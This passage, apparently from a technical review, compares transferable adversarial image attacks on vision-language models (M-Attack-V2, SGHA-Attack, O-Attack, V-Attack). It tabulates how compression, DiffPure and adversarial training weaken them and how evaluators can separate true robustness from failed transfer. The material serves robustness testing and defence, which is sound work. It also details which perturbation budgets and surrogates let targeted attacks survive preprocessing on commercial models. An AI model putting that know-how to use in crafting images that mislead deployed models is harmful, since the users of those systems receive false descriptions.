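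O-Attack also lowered accuracy on questions about the source images from 61% to 16%, averaged over six models. The damage therefore extends beyond descriptions, but the answers did not necessarily fit the target.

M-Attack-V2, SGHA-Attack, MPCAttack, O-Attack and the attack by Zini and colleagues all target whole scenes, so their success rates don't apply to changing a single concept. Turning a dog into a cat could be easier than changing a whole scene, since less has to change, or harder, since the two animals differ in the kind of detail that transfers badly.

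### Compression, blurring and purification

A service may resize or compress an image before the model receives it. Both operations remove fine patterns first. If an attacker changes four neighbouring pixel values by +8, −8, +8 and −8, halving the image's size averages the changes to zero, but a change of +8 to all four remains.

*SGHA-Attack* measured the effect on 1,000 images at 8/255. These are the results for LLaVA:

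| Processing | Any wrong description | Target description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% |
| Colours reduced to 4 bits | 94% | 76% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 70% | 38% |
| ComDefend (compression by a neural network) | 46% | 18% |
| DiffPure (purification by a diffusion model) | 37% | 12% |

Without processing, nearly every wrong description was the one the attacker intended. After JPEG compression, only about half were, and after DiffPure, about a third. Some targeted attacks therefore still cause errors after processing, but not the intended ones, so counting every wrong answer as a successful attack would hide most of the benefit of processing.

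Reducing colours to 4 bits does little to remove changes of at most 8, even though the 16 remaining levels are 17 steps apart. A change of 8 pushes about 47% of pixel values across a rounding boundary, and each of those values then moves by 17, so the average change is still 8.

Compression weakens attacks less when they use larger budgets and random crops. With M-Attack-V2 at 16/255, JPEG compression at the same quality lowered the success rate on GPT-4o only from 99% to 97%, but the share of descriptions with all keywords fell from 40% to 20%. This is the clearest case of lost detail, and it is not visible in the overall success rate. On Gemini 2.5, the success rate fell from 97% to 82% and the share with all keywords from 22% to 18%. Neither changed much on Claude 3.7.

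Purification is much more effective. A light setting of DiffPure reduced M-Attack-V2's success to 72% on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.5 and 20% on Claude 3.7. A strong setting reduced it to between 6% and 8% and left almost no full keyword matches, but at that strength the diffusion model nearly redraws the picture. Neither set of results includes how well the VLMs describe unattacked images after purification.

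The evidence for a single concept comes from V-Attack's test on LLaVA-1.5, where blurring weakened the attack somewhat but JPEG compression didn't. Because V-Attack's scoring includes half marks, it's unclear whether blurring brought the source object back or only removed the target.

### Adversarially trained encoders

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacked images during training so that small perturbations change its features less. The comparison of attacks on image classifiers by Wang and colleagues includes one such network. All perturbations came from an ordinary ResNet-50 at 16/255, and the success rate is the share of images that the attacked classifier got wrong. I-FGSM is the basic loop of gradient steps, and GRA is a stronger later attack:

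| Attacked classifier | I-FGSM | GRA |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, ordinary training | 16% | 71% |
| ViT, ordinary training | 8% | 46% |
| Classifier behind DiffPure | 9% | 41% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 40% | 50% |

The adversarially trained network stands out because a much stronger attack than I-FGSM added only 10 points, compared with 55 for Swin. I-FGSM's 40% on this network is the highest of the four, but most of those images are probably ones that the network misclassifies without any attack, since adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy.

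These attacks are untargeted and the networks are classifiers, so the figures don't measure how precisely an attacker could change a concept in a VLM with an adversarially trained encoder. Transfer tests on such a VLM are also hard to interpret, because its encoder will differ from an ordinary CLIP surrogate in both what it has learned and how robust it is, and both differences lower the success rate.

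### A robust model or a failed transfer

M-Attack succeeded far more often on GPT-4o than on Claude 3.5, which suggested that Claude models were more robust. The order is reversed on the newer models, with success rates of 40% on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Either family's robustness may have changed, or one family may have become less similar to the CLIP surrogates and the other more similar. The success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

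Changing the surrogates is the most informative test for someone without access to the model. M-Attack-V2's developers ran their attack with different pairs of surrogates and got these success rates:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| Two CLIP models, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| Two CLIP models, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 59% | 70% |
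| Two DINOv2 models | 91% | 81% | 5% |

An evaluator would have called Claude 3.7 robust with three of the four pairs, but the fourth showed that it wasn't. Adding two surrogates of other kinds raised M-Attack-V2's success against GPT-6 Astra by 13 points, so at least part of that model's resistance is likewise due to attacks failing to transfer from the surrogates.

Before changing surrogates, the evaluator should confirm that the attack works at all by running it against an open VLM that contains one of the surrogate encoders and scoring the VLM's answers rather than the similarity on the surrogate. If those answers don't change from dog to cat, the attack's failure on a commercial model isn't evidence about that model. Testing a second open VLM, whose encoder wasn't used in the attack, then roughly shows how much of the effect survives an ordinary transfer. SGHA-Attack's rerun would have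 been easier to interpret with both controls.

The wrong answers also show how an attack failed. If the attacked model describes the original scene in full detail, the perturbation has barely affected its features. If it describes a blurry picture or some other animal, its features moved, but not to where the attacker wanted. An untargeted attack at the same budget directly tests whether the model's features can be disturbed. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, is easy to disturb, but the attack by Zini and colleagues couldn't steer it toward a chosen answer.

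Developers who test their own model don't need to rely on transfer. They can compute gradients through the whole system, including any resizing or compression, and run the attack from several random starting points until more steps no longer help. If this attack changes the concept at 2/255 while transferred ones fail at 16/255, the model is protected only because the attacker lacks a good surrogate, which could change when someone releases a similar encoder. If the direct attack also fails, that is evidence of robustness for the budget and kind of change tested.

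After a series of failed transfers, an outside evaluator can claim at most something like "none of these four attacks, computed on these surrogates at 16/255, replaced the dog in more than 5% of 480 images", together with the same attacks' success rate on an open model.
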